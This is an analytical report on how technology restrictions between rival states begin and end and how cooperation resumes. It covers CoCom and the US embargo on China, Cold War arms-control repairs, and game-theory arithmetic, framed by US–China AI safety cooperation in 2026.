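# How long technology restrictions between rival states last, and how cooperation on AI safety resumes after a break

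## What decoupling, rupture and repair mean

On 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce extended its controls on advanced computer chips to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Three days later Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They promised more cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI), according to a Chinese account relayed in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

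Rivals have mixed hostility and cooperation before. In 1949 the United States and its allies began an embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc. Since then, governments have repeatedly cut a rival off from goods and knowledge, walked out of talks, and later returned, sometimes with an embargo still in place. This pattern matters for AI because some of AI's dangers cross borders. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists risks that no state can manage alone as one reason rivals cooperate.

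### The terms

Technology decoupling is the deliberate use of law or policy to cut flows of technology, components, knowledge or researchers between states. States usually do this through export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to a destination or buyer, or allow it only under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes one such rule, which the bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, released on 7 October 2022 to control advanced computing chips. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States designed its chip controls to protect its advantage in AI.

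A rupture is the suspension or end, announced or not, of an official channel or joint programme that had been working. For example, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a dialogue devoted to AI, with further rounds planned, but the talks then lapsed.

Repair is the return of working cooperation after a rupture, whether or not the technology restrictions end. In 1988, after the break over Afghanistan, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with easing progress on arms control. The Western embargo, which the allies ran through the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), stayed in force until 1994.

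In nuclear strategy, strategic stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other will. Two nuclear powers come close to it when each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) recall a parable of instability that the strategist Thomas Schelling gave in 1960, in which an armed homeowner comes upon a burglar and either may shoot merely because he expects the other to. Chinese diplomacy in 2026 uses "strategic stability" much more broadly. In *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi describes a relationship with "cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences, and promises of peace". Two states could fit that description even if their arsenals were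 dangerously vulnerable, so it is not evidence of stability in the nuclear sense.

A stability measure is an arrangement that lowers the risk of war or accident between rivals. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, for example, fly unarmed aircraft with standardised sensors over one another's territory so that each can see what the others' forces are doing. The AI safety channel reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) would also be a stability measure if the two governments use it.

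### What can break separately

Technology flows, political or military channels, and joint technical work can each break down or recover while the others stay the same. After the Shenzhen meeting, for example, the political channel between the United States and China was opening even as the flow of chips narrowed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports.

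Rival states have also shared safety know-how during an embargo. In the early 1960s, while CoCom's controls were in force, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain this exception by noting that both sides gained from preventing an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

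Research ties also change independently of government cooperation. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and Bucknall and colleagues find that it has kept that place, although governments have cooperated far less. Their chart omits 2023 and 2024 because those years are incomplete, so it covers only the first months of the October 2022 chip controls and provides little evidence of how decoupling affects research.

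Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination, in which parties agree on a goal and pursue it independently, and collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. They cite the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed shared intentions on AI, as an example of coordination, and a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes as an example of collaboration. Rivals can usually agree on a declaration sooner than they can run a joint test, so treating the two as equal would make repair look quicker than it is.

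### Four dates for every case

Four dates make cases from different decades comparable:

- The rupture, when a government suspends or ends a working channel or programme. If talks merely lapse, the last meeting is the nearest available date.
- The first official contact, when people with authority to speak for both governments take up the matter again. Private conferences of scientists do not count.
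- The first working agreement, under which both sides actually do something: open a line, exchange data, run a test. A statement of shared intentions does not count.
- The end of the restriction, when the rule or law that cut the technology flow ceases to bind.

Repair time is the time from the rupture to the first working agreement. The length of a restriction is measured separately, from the date it began, because many restrictions began well before the rupture or some time after it. A restriction can end decades after the first working agreement, or never. If it is still in force, its length so far is only a minimum.

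A restriction ends when the technology can legally flow freely again, so easing the rules is not enough. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but exporters still needed a licence. Repealing a single rule may not end a restriction either. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but added new licence requirements, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

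### Why rivals who would both gain may still not cooperate

Two states may fail to cooperate even when both prefer cooperation to every other outcome. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the rest get nothing. From best to worst, each hunter's preferences are sharing the stag, chasing a rabbit while the others wait, everyone chasing rabbits, and waiting alone. Jervis applies the same ranking to arms policy, where the outcomes are mutual disarmament, staying armed while the other side disarms, an arms race, and being the only one to disarm.

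Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each player does best by cooperating if the other does too, so trust is enough for them to cooperate. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by exploiting a cooperative partner, so one who expects only one round should defect however much he trusts the other. Much of the argument about any pair of rivals is therefore about which game they are in, and neither government can directly observe the other's preferences.

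Officials sometimes reason in such rankings. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the cases in which Britain built, Russia built, or both did, and favoured building. It did not mention the case in which neither built.

Put numbers on the outcomes. They are illustrative, and each entry is the payoff to the state whose choice the row shows.

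| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The state cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| The state defects | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate. Cooperating yields 4p on average, and defecting yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Cooperating therefore yields more only if 4p > 2 + p, that is, if p > 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to cooperate will defect, even though it prefers mutual cooperation to every other outcome in the table.

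Trusting a defector loses 2 (2 − 0), and distrusting a cooperator loses 1 (4 − 3). The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, or 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky model the same problem in terms of suspicion, the probability each side assigns to its rival being a "bad type" that defects whatever happens. Peace requires that neither side's suspicion exceed a cut-off, which is 1/3 for the payoffs above. Suppose everyone knows that state A is benign, but A puts the chance that B is bad at 40 per cent. A defects out of fear, and B foresees this and defects too, even though it knows A is benign. Low suspicion on both sides does not guarantee peace when the two move at the same time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since each side may defect simply because it expects the other to.

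### How stability measures could help

If both states have a secure deterrent, meaning forces that would survive an attack and could punish it, a state whose rival cheats is no longer helpless. Its payoff rises from 0 to 1, which is still worse than under mutual defection. The expected payoff from cooperating becomes 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which exceeds the 2 + p expected from defecting when p is above 1/2. The government with 60 per cent confidence now cooperates, even though its opinion of its rival has not changed.

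Jervis explains the reasoning behind the arithmetic. States that can survive being cheated need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. Much depends on how vulnerable leaders feel. In the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

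A deterrent can fail to encourage cooperation if it also makes open hostility more comfortable. The threshold depends on the gap between the payoffs for being exploited and for mutual defection, so if the deterrent also raises the mutual defection payoff from 2 to 3, the threshold returns to 2/3. In Jervis's account, the best case is a state that suffers little if others cheat but suffers greatly if cooperation collapses. He adds that a state that alone becomes invulnerable gains a base from which to exploit others, and they will arm in response. A deterrent therefore helps when it protects both sides from betrayal and leaves hostility harmful to both.

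Other stability measures affect what each side can see. Suppose one state moves first and a benign rival copies its move. If the first state defects, it gets 2, because the rival then defects too. If it cooperates, it gets 4p, so it needs only p > 1/2 to cooperate, the same improvement that the deterrent brought. But if a benign rival mistakes cooperation for defection one time in ten, the threshold rises to 5/9, and at one time in four it returns to 2/3. This is an example of a general result in Acemoglu and Wolitzky that taking turns favours peace as long as misreadings are rare. Overflights and notification rules are attempts to keep misreadings rare.

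Peace can also depend on whether a state learns that its rival has misread it. In the repeated version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, two benign states eventually learn each other's nature and settle into peace if both know what each has perceived. When perceptions stay private, one error can trap the pair in permanent conflict. This is the best theoretical case for a hotline or an incident channel (a standing line on which governments warn each other of a dangerous event), because it gives each side a way to discover the misreading.

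### What the game leaves out

The largest omission is time. States meet repeatedly, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses that this lets them reward and punish each other, if they can tell cooperation from defection. Even a second round changes the calculation, because a state that risks cooperating in the first gains information about its partner. If benign states cooperate in the first round and continue only with a partner who did the same, while hostile states always defect, then cooperating at the start yields 6p + 2 over both rounds and defecting yields p + 4. The threshold therefore drops to 2/5.

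A hostile state might behave well in the first round to cheat in the second. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that costly gestures can still reassure, but only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation.

The game also leaves out domestic politics. It treats each state as a single actor, but an economist quoted by NDTV traced the November 2026 curbs to divisions inside the US administration. A legislature can also write a restriction into law, and the executive then cannot lift it alone, however much it trusts the other side. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which roughly illustrates Jervis's worry that leaders cannot bind their successors. But a change of leader can also help repair relations, as in McGillivray and Smith's (2000) model, where a state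 punishes a particular leader and stops when that leader leaves office, so a new government can start afresh.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* goes further and argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models, because the real difficulty is enforcing agreements without a central authority. The objection is especially strong for technology restrictions, since an embargo needs more than two players. CoCom required allies to give up sales of their own, and the November 2026 rule requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Whether an embargo stops the flow to a rival therefore depends partly on countries that are not in the table.

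## 1949–1979: the Western embargo, the Cuban missile crisis and détente

The Soviet Union could get round an American embargo by buying the same machine in Britain or West Germany, so the United States spent 1948 and 1949 persuading its allies to refuse sales as well. Early in 1949 Britain and France drew up a joint list of goods to withhold. According to a CIA account, they based it on the American lists but made it much shorter. Officials from six countries met informally in Paris that October. CoCom's framework was complete by November, and the committee began work on 1 January 1950.

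### How CoCom worked

CoCom was not based on a treaty, and according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter on the committee, the members probably never wrote their agreement down. Delegates agreed unanimously on common lists in Paris, and each government applied them through its own laws and licensing offices. The decisions were not legally binding. Members kept their work confidential because publicity might have forced some to leave, either because of opposition at home or because the controls conflicted with national law.

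The embargo used three lists. Those for munitions and atomic energy caused little argument. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods, meaning nominally civilian products with military potential, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. This list had three grades. Members agreed not to sell goods in the first grade, to sell those in the second only up to a set quantity, and to sell those in the third only if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

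A firm could still ask for an exception. Its government took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris, where any one member could block it.

American money held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act, Congress threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc, but no administration ever carried out the threat. By 1955 aid had fallen to about $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to about $2.5 billion, so an ally now had more to lose by complying with the embargo than by defying the United States. CoCom nevertheless outlived the aid by decades, so money explains how it began better than why it lasted. The 1979 chapter reports that Europeans and Japanese still thought the committee useful.

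### The lists, 1949–1976

The members never published their lists, so the best available figures are estimates by two researchers, Cupitt and McIntyre, based on national lists and private interviews. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* reproduces the estimates.

| Change in the embargo list | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with the Korean War (late 1949 to early 1952) | 86 | 285 |
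| First cut (March to August 1954) | 265 | 170 |
| Second cut (March to July 1958) | 181 | 118 |
| Partial regrowth (by August 1965) | 118 | 161 |
| Slow decline (by March 1976) | 161 | 149 |

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, more than tripled the list. A year after the armistice the members cut it by more than a third, and in 1958 they cut it by about a third again. According to the chapter, they did so because tension had eased and the Europeans wanted to keep the definition of "strategic" as narrow as possible so that they could trade. A later review, of a list of about 120 items, changed less. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that review records that the members removed five items, added five, and failed to agree on five more in electronics, including radio transmitters and radar.

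Each item on the list is a category of goods, so the number of items is a crude measure of how much the embargo stopped. A new technical definition can halve or double the goods a category covers without changing the count. By the 1970s, exceptions mattered more than the count. Their approved value rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, far faster than prices rose. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study that compares CoCom with present-day controls on China, puts exceptions under détente in the thousands each year. That looks too high, because the 1979 chapter counts 4,423 from 1971 to 1975, or roughly 885 a year. The United States, which had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo, made about half of the requests for exceptions, probably because its firms led the world in computers and had the most to sell.

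### A separate embargo on China

The United States treated China more harshly than it treated the Soviet Union. In *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s*, Huang describes how Washington shut down trade with China in six months. On 29 June 1950, days after the Korean War began, the State Department required two oil companies to stop their shipments to China. In July the Commerce Department revoked licence applications for capital goods with several uses. After Chinese troops entered the war, the Commerce Department announced on 3 December that every export to China would need a licence, and in practice it granted none. On 16 December the government froze Chinese assets and banned imports. Trade between the two countries was worth $191 million in 1950, more than a fifth of China's total foreign trade.

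*China-U.S. Trade* (Holliday and Hardt, 1981) sets out the legal basis for the US restrictions on China, which mattered a great deal twenty years later. The export embargo rested on the Export Control Act of 1949, and the asset freeze and import ban on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Both laws left the decision to the executive, but in 1951 Congress denied China most-favoured-nation treatment, the ordinary low tariff that a country gives most of its trading partners.

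Under American pressure, the allies adopted a second, much longer list for China in 1952, and a sister body called ChinCom administered it. According to a CIA paper, Britain, Japan, France and West Germany pressed for changes to this "China differential" from 1954, largely on behalf of commercial interests. They also objected on principle to treating one communist state differently from the rest. Britain also had to consider Hong Kong, which depended on the mainland for food and water.

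In April 1957 the United States offered to ease the allied trade controls on China in return for tighter controls on the Soviet bloc in Europe (Papers Past, *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*). It would keep its own ban on trade with China. The British ambassador, Harold Caccia, had already been pressing Washington to move faster. In his *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary* he complained of press reports that talks might be three months away, much later than he had understood from John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state.

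Britain then acted alone. On 30 May 1957 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). He said the ChinCom talks had lasted three weeks, but an opposition member replied that they had lasted more than three years. Lloyd did not yet know what the other allies would do but expected most of them to follow. The change to Britain's export order took effect in the first week of June (Hansard, 1957), and the differential disappeared that year. Because one set of lists now covered China and the Soviet bloc, the 1958 cuts applied to China too.

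The differential lasted about five years and ended against American wishes, without any improvement in relations between Washington and Beijing. Members can easily leave an informal embargo, and Britain left the part that cost it most while staying in the rest.

### How the American embargo on China ended

The United States now maintained a total embargo on China that its allies had given up. President Dwight Eisenhower privately disliked it. He told his cabinet that cutting China off forced it to depend on Moscow, and that trade could divide the two. Most of the cabinet disagreed, and Eisenhower did not press the point. Dulles argued that isolation was the strongest pressure available, and that a China wholly dependent on the Soviet Union would become a burden to it. Congress was hostile to any softening. Huang finds that American firms mostly kept quiet, partly because they feared looking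 unpatriotic and partly because the Chinese market was too small to fight for.

Years of talks between American and Chinese diplomats also produced almost nothing. They met in Geneva in June 1954 to discuss detained citizens, and regular talks between ambassadors began there in August 1955 and later moved to Warsaw. The ambassadors quickly agreed to let each other's citizens go home. China then proposed starting with trade and cultural exchange, but Dulles first wanted China to promise not to use force against Taiwan, a demand Beijing regarded as interference in its internal affairs.

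Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 determined to change relations with China. The State Department's summary of its documents on his China policy shows that he removed the embargo in small steps, each a signal to Beijing. He first ordered economic controls relaxed on 26 June 1969. Officials took up trade and travel measures that the Johnson administration had rejected in its final year. CIA's *U.S. China Policy* lists some of the steps taken in 1970. In April the government began to license selected non-strategic exports. In July Nixon approved the sale to China of 80 Italian trucks with American parts, and in August American oil companies abroad were allowed to refuel ships carrying non-strategic goods to China.

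Diplomacy moved less steadily. China cancelled a meeting in Warsaw planned for February 1969. The ambassadors met twice early in 1970, and at the second meeting China invited an American envoy to Beijing. The US invasion of Cambodia stopped the talks that spring. Pakistan's president then carried messages until Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971. The trade measures continued through the interruption, which suggests that a president who controls a restriction can use it to keep sending signals when talks have stopped.

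Historians differ on when the US embargo on China ended. Song's *Economic Normalization* gives 14 April 1971, but on that day Nixon only asked for a list of non-strategic goods that firms might export freely (*Statement Announcing Changes in Trade and Travel Restrictions With the People's Republic*, 1971). The list came on 10 June, with some 1,000 items in 142 categories by Time's count. The June date is therefore better, and by that date the embargo had lasted twenty and a half years. Nixon noted that none of his April measures needed legislation.

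After the embargo ended, CoCom's strategic controls still restricted technology exports to China, as they did exports to the Soviet Union. Holliday and Hardt report that US–China trade rose from almost nothing in 1970 to more than $900 million in 1974, but farm products made up more than four-fifths of American exports to China in each year from 1972 to 1974. When grain sales fell in 1975, total trade halved.

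Measures that needed more than a presidential order took longer to lift. The assets that were frozen in December 1950 stayed frozen until the two governments settled their claims in 1979, after agreeing in principle in 1973. Congress had withdrawn ordinary tariff treatment in 1951 and restored it only when it approved a trade agreement on 24 January 1980. The statutory restriction outlasted the executive one by more than eight years, although both had the same target and origin.

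### Repair after the missile crisis

On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and that the US Navy would stop further shipments of weapons. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. The two men had bargained largely by letter, and messages took hours to encode, send and translate. Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance on Moscow radio because it was faster.

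Cooperation followed quickly. In December 1962, at the disarmament conference in Geneva, the United States proposed a direct communications link, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in April 1963. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June, eight months after Kennedy's speech, and the line opened on 30 August. It carried text by teleprinter because speech, though quicker, would have left more room for mistranslation and hasty replies. The United States supplied machines that printed the Latin alphabet, and the Soviet Union supplied Cyrillic ones. Both sides encrypted messages with a commercially available device, so neither had to reveal its own ciphers.

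A ban on nuclear tests took a little longer. The two powers and Britain had been negotiating one since 1958, and the main obstacle was inspection. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year, which the Americans thought too few. In the summer of 1963 the negotiators dropped underground tests from the ban, and on 5 August the three countries signed a treaty that covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory, so the treaty required little trust, but it allowed testing to continue underground.

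The hotline came eight months after Kennedy's speech in October 1962, and the test ban nine and a half months after it. No official channel closed during the crisis. The embassies stayed open and the leaders wrote to each other throughout, so the case shows how quickly rivals can build on a channel that survives a crisis, not how quickly they can reopen one that has closed. For nuclear testing, the count should arguably start on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union ended an informal moratorium that both sides had observed since late 1958. Measured from then, cooperation on testing took 23 months to return.

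The allies did not loosen export controls after the Cuban missile crisis. In November 1962, weeks after the crisis, NATO's council recommended that members stop selling the Soviet Union large-diameter pipe, which it needed for oil pipelines. Kennedy approved wheat sales in October 1963, but wheat was not a technology the allies feared losing. CoCom's list grew from 118 items in July 1958 to 161 in August 1965. There is no usable count in between, so these figures can't show how much of the rise came after the crisis, but they give no sign that the hotline and the test ban loosened the embargo.

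Despite the embargo, American scientists described permissive action links to their Soviet counterparts. These locks prevent a crew from arming a nuclear weapon until a higher authority releases a code. Kennedy had ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) cites the exchange as a precedent.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes from this case that a record of contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. This is plausible, since an offer of advice about nuclear locks from a stranger might look like a trick. But one exchange cannot show that the earlier contacts were necessary. The missile crisis also does not fully explain American interest in the locks, because the Americans were already worried enough about unauthorised use to order them four months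 before it.

### Parity and the agreements of 1972

In 1962 the United States had several times as many strategic nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. By about 1969 the two had roughly equal numbers of land-based intercontinental missiles, which made limits easier to negotiate. When one side is far ahead, the weaker side refuses a freeze because it would be held in second place, and the stronger side refuses equal ceilings because it would lose its lead. When the two are nearly equal, a freeze doesn't change either side's rank, and each may prefer it to paying for another round of building.

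Exact parity also mattered less once both sides had a secure deterrent and could tolerate the risk of some cheating. Reconnaissance satellites lowered that risk, because each side could now count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors.

Missile defences threatened this balance. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and expects to lose 80 per cent of them in a first strike, leaving 200. If its rival can intercept 100, the other 100 get through. If the rival doubles its interceptors to 200, none get through. To get 100 through again, the state needs 1,500 missiles, of which 300 would survive a first strike. In this made-up example, the state must build five missiles for every interceptor its rival adds, so limiting defences was also a way to limit missiles.

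The two governments had planned to announce arms talks in August 1968, but President Lyndon Johnson called them off when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August. Talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. On 30 September 1971 the two sides signed the first agreements from the talks, one to notify each other of nuclear accidents and another to move the hotline to satellites. In Moscow in May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors at each, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers and the United States with more warheads and bombers, a rough equality that both sides accepted.

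At the same summit, the two navies agreed rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. Crews had been harassing one another for years, and a collision or mock attack could have started a real fight. The Incidents at Sea Agreement banned simulated attacks, set signals for dangerous manoeuvres, and required the navies to meet every year to review complaints. It did not limit the size of either fleet, so neither side had to weaken itself.

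The governments also signed agreements on science and technology and on space. In the same year they joined other countries in founding the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, where scientists from East and West worked on shared problems such as energy and the environment. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* notes that some officials feared espionage, and argues that it never became a major problem because the institute did no secret research. The article gives no evidence for this, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since there is little to steal from an institute that publishes its research.

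The space agreement led to a more difficult project, a joint flight. On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo capsule docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit, and the crews visited each other. The spacecraft used different air at different pressures, so the Americans built a module that served as an airlock between them. The engineers agreed on how the docking mechanisms would meet, and each side then built its own. They exchanged a good deal of information about the docking connection but kept most details of the rest of their spacecraft to themselves. The two countries trained and flew together while CoCom still restricted the sale of computers.

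### Trade tied to emigration, and controls on know-how

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods ordinary tariff treatment. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik objected to Soviet limits on emigration, especially of Jews, and attached an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974. It denied ordinary tariffs and government credits to non-market economies that restricted emigration, although the president could waive the rule with the approval of Congress. The amendment was a clear case of linkage, since it made trade terms depend on Soviet emigration policy.

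President Gerald Ford's administration looked for a compromise from August to October 1974, according to the chapter headings of the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* (2012). Moscow rejected the terms between December 1974 and January 1975, and the trade agreement never took effect. The joint Apollo–Soyuz mission still flew six months later. By August 1975 the two governments were again discussing American grain and Soviet oil, and on 20 October they signed a five-year agreement on grain sales.

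Congress did not lift the amendment for Russia until December 2012, almost 38 years after Ford signed the law. By then the dispute had ended, the Soviet Union had dissolved and both sponsors had died. Russia had received ordinary tariffs for the previous twenty years through waivers and findings that it complied, so the law offended Russia more than it restricted trade. In October 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the same law's waiver to extend ordinary tariffs to China, and Congress agreed three months later. Washington's growing interest in China explains why it treated China differently from the Soviet Union, since neither the law's text nor China's political system had changed enough to account for it.

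In 1976 a Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics firm Texas Instruments, argued that the United States was wrong to focus its export controls on finished products. A buyer who learns how to design and make computers can produce as many as he likes, instead of getting a single finished machine. As *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts, the Bucy report recommended controlling "design and manufacturing know-how", and the Defense Department then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas.

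The argument makes sense, but officials can't ask whether an engineer's knowledge is going to a shipyard or a hospital, as they can with a machine, because it serves both. The report argued that even commercial use of computers should be controlled, because it would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. By that reasoning, almost any modern industry is strategic. The shift doesn't show in the length of CoCom's list, which had 151 items in 1972 and 149 in 1976.

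The White House also began to use controls as rewards and punishments. Washington restricted oil and gas equipment that CoCom allowed, hoping to influence Soviet conduct, a policy Carter's staff called "conditioned flexibility". Some State Department officials wanted to relax controls to encourage arms agreements. The allies disliked both approaches, since they had joined CoCom to keep weapons technology from the Soviet bloc, not to support American foreign policy in general.

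### Did crisis and parity speed up repair?

The quick recovery after October 1962 is good evidence that a frightening crisis can help rivals cooperate, and the hotline is the strongest example. The leaders had just discovered that their messages were too slow, and they fixed the problem within a year. Both governments had already proposed better communications earlier in 1962 as part of wider disarmament plans, but the crisis seems to have made the idea urgent enough to sign as a separate agreement. The test ban is weaker evidence, because negotiators had been close to one before and the settlement depended on leaving underground tests out of the ban.

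Nuclear parity cannot explain the agreements of 1963, when the United States was still far ahead. It better explains why both sides could accept a freeze on missiles in 1972. But it has little to do with docking spacecraft or founding a research institute, and discussions about the institute had begun under Johnson, before the Soviet Union caught up. Even if parity brought about the 1972 summit, it was probably not the reason for everything the leaders signed there.

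China fits neither explanation, because in 1971 it was nowhere near nuclear parity with the United States and the two countries had not just come through a crisis of their own. They did share an adversary, the Soviet Union. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and Nixon saw the quarrel as both a danger and an opportunity. According to the State Department's summary, his administration was exaggerating the Soviet threat by early 1971 to encourage Beijing.

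The Sino-Soviet split may also explain much of the Soviet cases. When test-ban negotiators arrived in Moscow in July 1963, Soviet and Chinese delegations were holding bitter and fruitless talks there, and Khrushchev had less reason than before to spare Chinese feelings. In 1972 Nixon visited Beijing in February and Moscow in May. CIA's *Soviet Thinking About the Danger of a Sino-US Rapprochement* examined Soviet anxiety that American gestures would turn China further against the Soviet Union. If Soviet leaders had that worry, it gave them a reason for a summit unrelated to missile numbers.

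Nixon fits the theory that a new leader can start afresh, and according to the documents the first push on China came from him. Kennedy and Khrushchev do not fit it, because they repaired the damage from a crisis they had caused themselves. A leader's wishes were also not always enough. In the 1950s Eisenhower believed much of what Nixon acted on in 1969 and had the same legal power to act, but his cabinet and Congress were against him and the Sino-Soviet alliance had not yet openly broken. Leaders probably mattered most in deciding when to take an opportunity that something else had created.

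Commercial interest loosened restrictions most where it faced the least resistance. British and Japanese traders helped end the China differential, and European pressure shortened the embargo lists in 1954 and 1958. American business had little influence on the US embargo on China, which lasted fourteen years after Britain dropped the differential. Commercial interest explains fairly well why the allied embargo shrank, but it is a poor explanation for why political cooperation resumed.

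On balance, crisis explains how quickly cooperation resumed better than parity does, though parity helped determine which arms agreements were possible. But there are only a handful of cases, and their causes overlap. In both 1963 and 1972, the fear of war, the split with China and the wish to trade all pushed Moscow in the same direction, and no comparable case had only one of these causes. None of these three pressures ended CoCom's control of strategic technology.

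### The dates

Two of the dates below involve a choice. Counting the 1955 working agreement to send American and Chinese citizens home would cut the repair time for China to under five years. Since no regular cooperation followed it, the table uses the February 1973 decision to open liaison offices in the two capitals. The 1975 grain agreement restored working trade relations but not the tariff terms that the Soviet Union had lost. The 1962 and 1968 cases lack a clear break, because contact continued in 1962 and the arms talks had not yet begun in 1968.

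| Case | Rupture | First official contact | First working agreement | Repair time | End of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China after the Korean intervention | 3 December 1950 | June 1954 (talks on detained citizens) | February 1973 | 22 years | 10 June 1971 for the total embargo; strategic controls remained |
| Cuban missile crisis | 22 October 1962 (start of the public crisis) | Contact never stopped | 20 June 1963 | 8 months | CoCom controls remained until 1994 |
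| Arms talks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia | 20 August 1968 | 17 November 1969 (formal talks) | 30 September 1971 | 37 months | CoCom controls remained until 1994 |
| US–Soviet trade agreement | January 1975 | By August 1975 | 20 October 1975 | 9 months | December 2012 for the Jackson–Vanik amendment |

The embargo on China ended before the first lasting working agreement, because Nixon lifted it to get talks started. With the Soviet Union, the agreements came first and the restrictions remained.

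## 1979–1994: the break over Afghanistan and the end of the embargo

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. American and Soviet scientists were then working together under eleven agreements, signed between 1972 and 1974, on subjects from cancer to ocean currents. By the end of 1983, the United States had let three of the agreements lapse and stopped negotiating the renewal of a fourth, and activity under the other seven had fallen below 20 per cent of its 1979 level. Much of this cooperation resumed between 1985 and 1989, but the embargo lasted until 1994.

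### What the two sides cut

Carter announced the first cuts on 4 January 1980, in his *Address to the Nation on the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan*. He asked the Senate to put off SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and he deferred most of the exchanges then under discussion. He also stopped licensing high technology for the Soviet Union and withheld 17 million tons of grain. A week later the Commerce Department suspended every outstanding export licence for the country and rejected eight applications to export high-technology goods, as Carter told Congress in *Shipments of Agricultural Commodities to the Soviet Union* (1980).

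The US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, also suspended exchanges after Moscow exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Dickson (1980) reported in *Nature* that the academy's council doubted that adjusting science to every political event did any long-term good, but that the academy's members had repeatedly asked the council to act.

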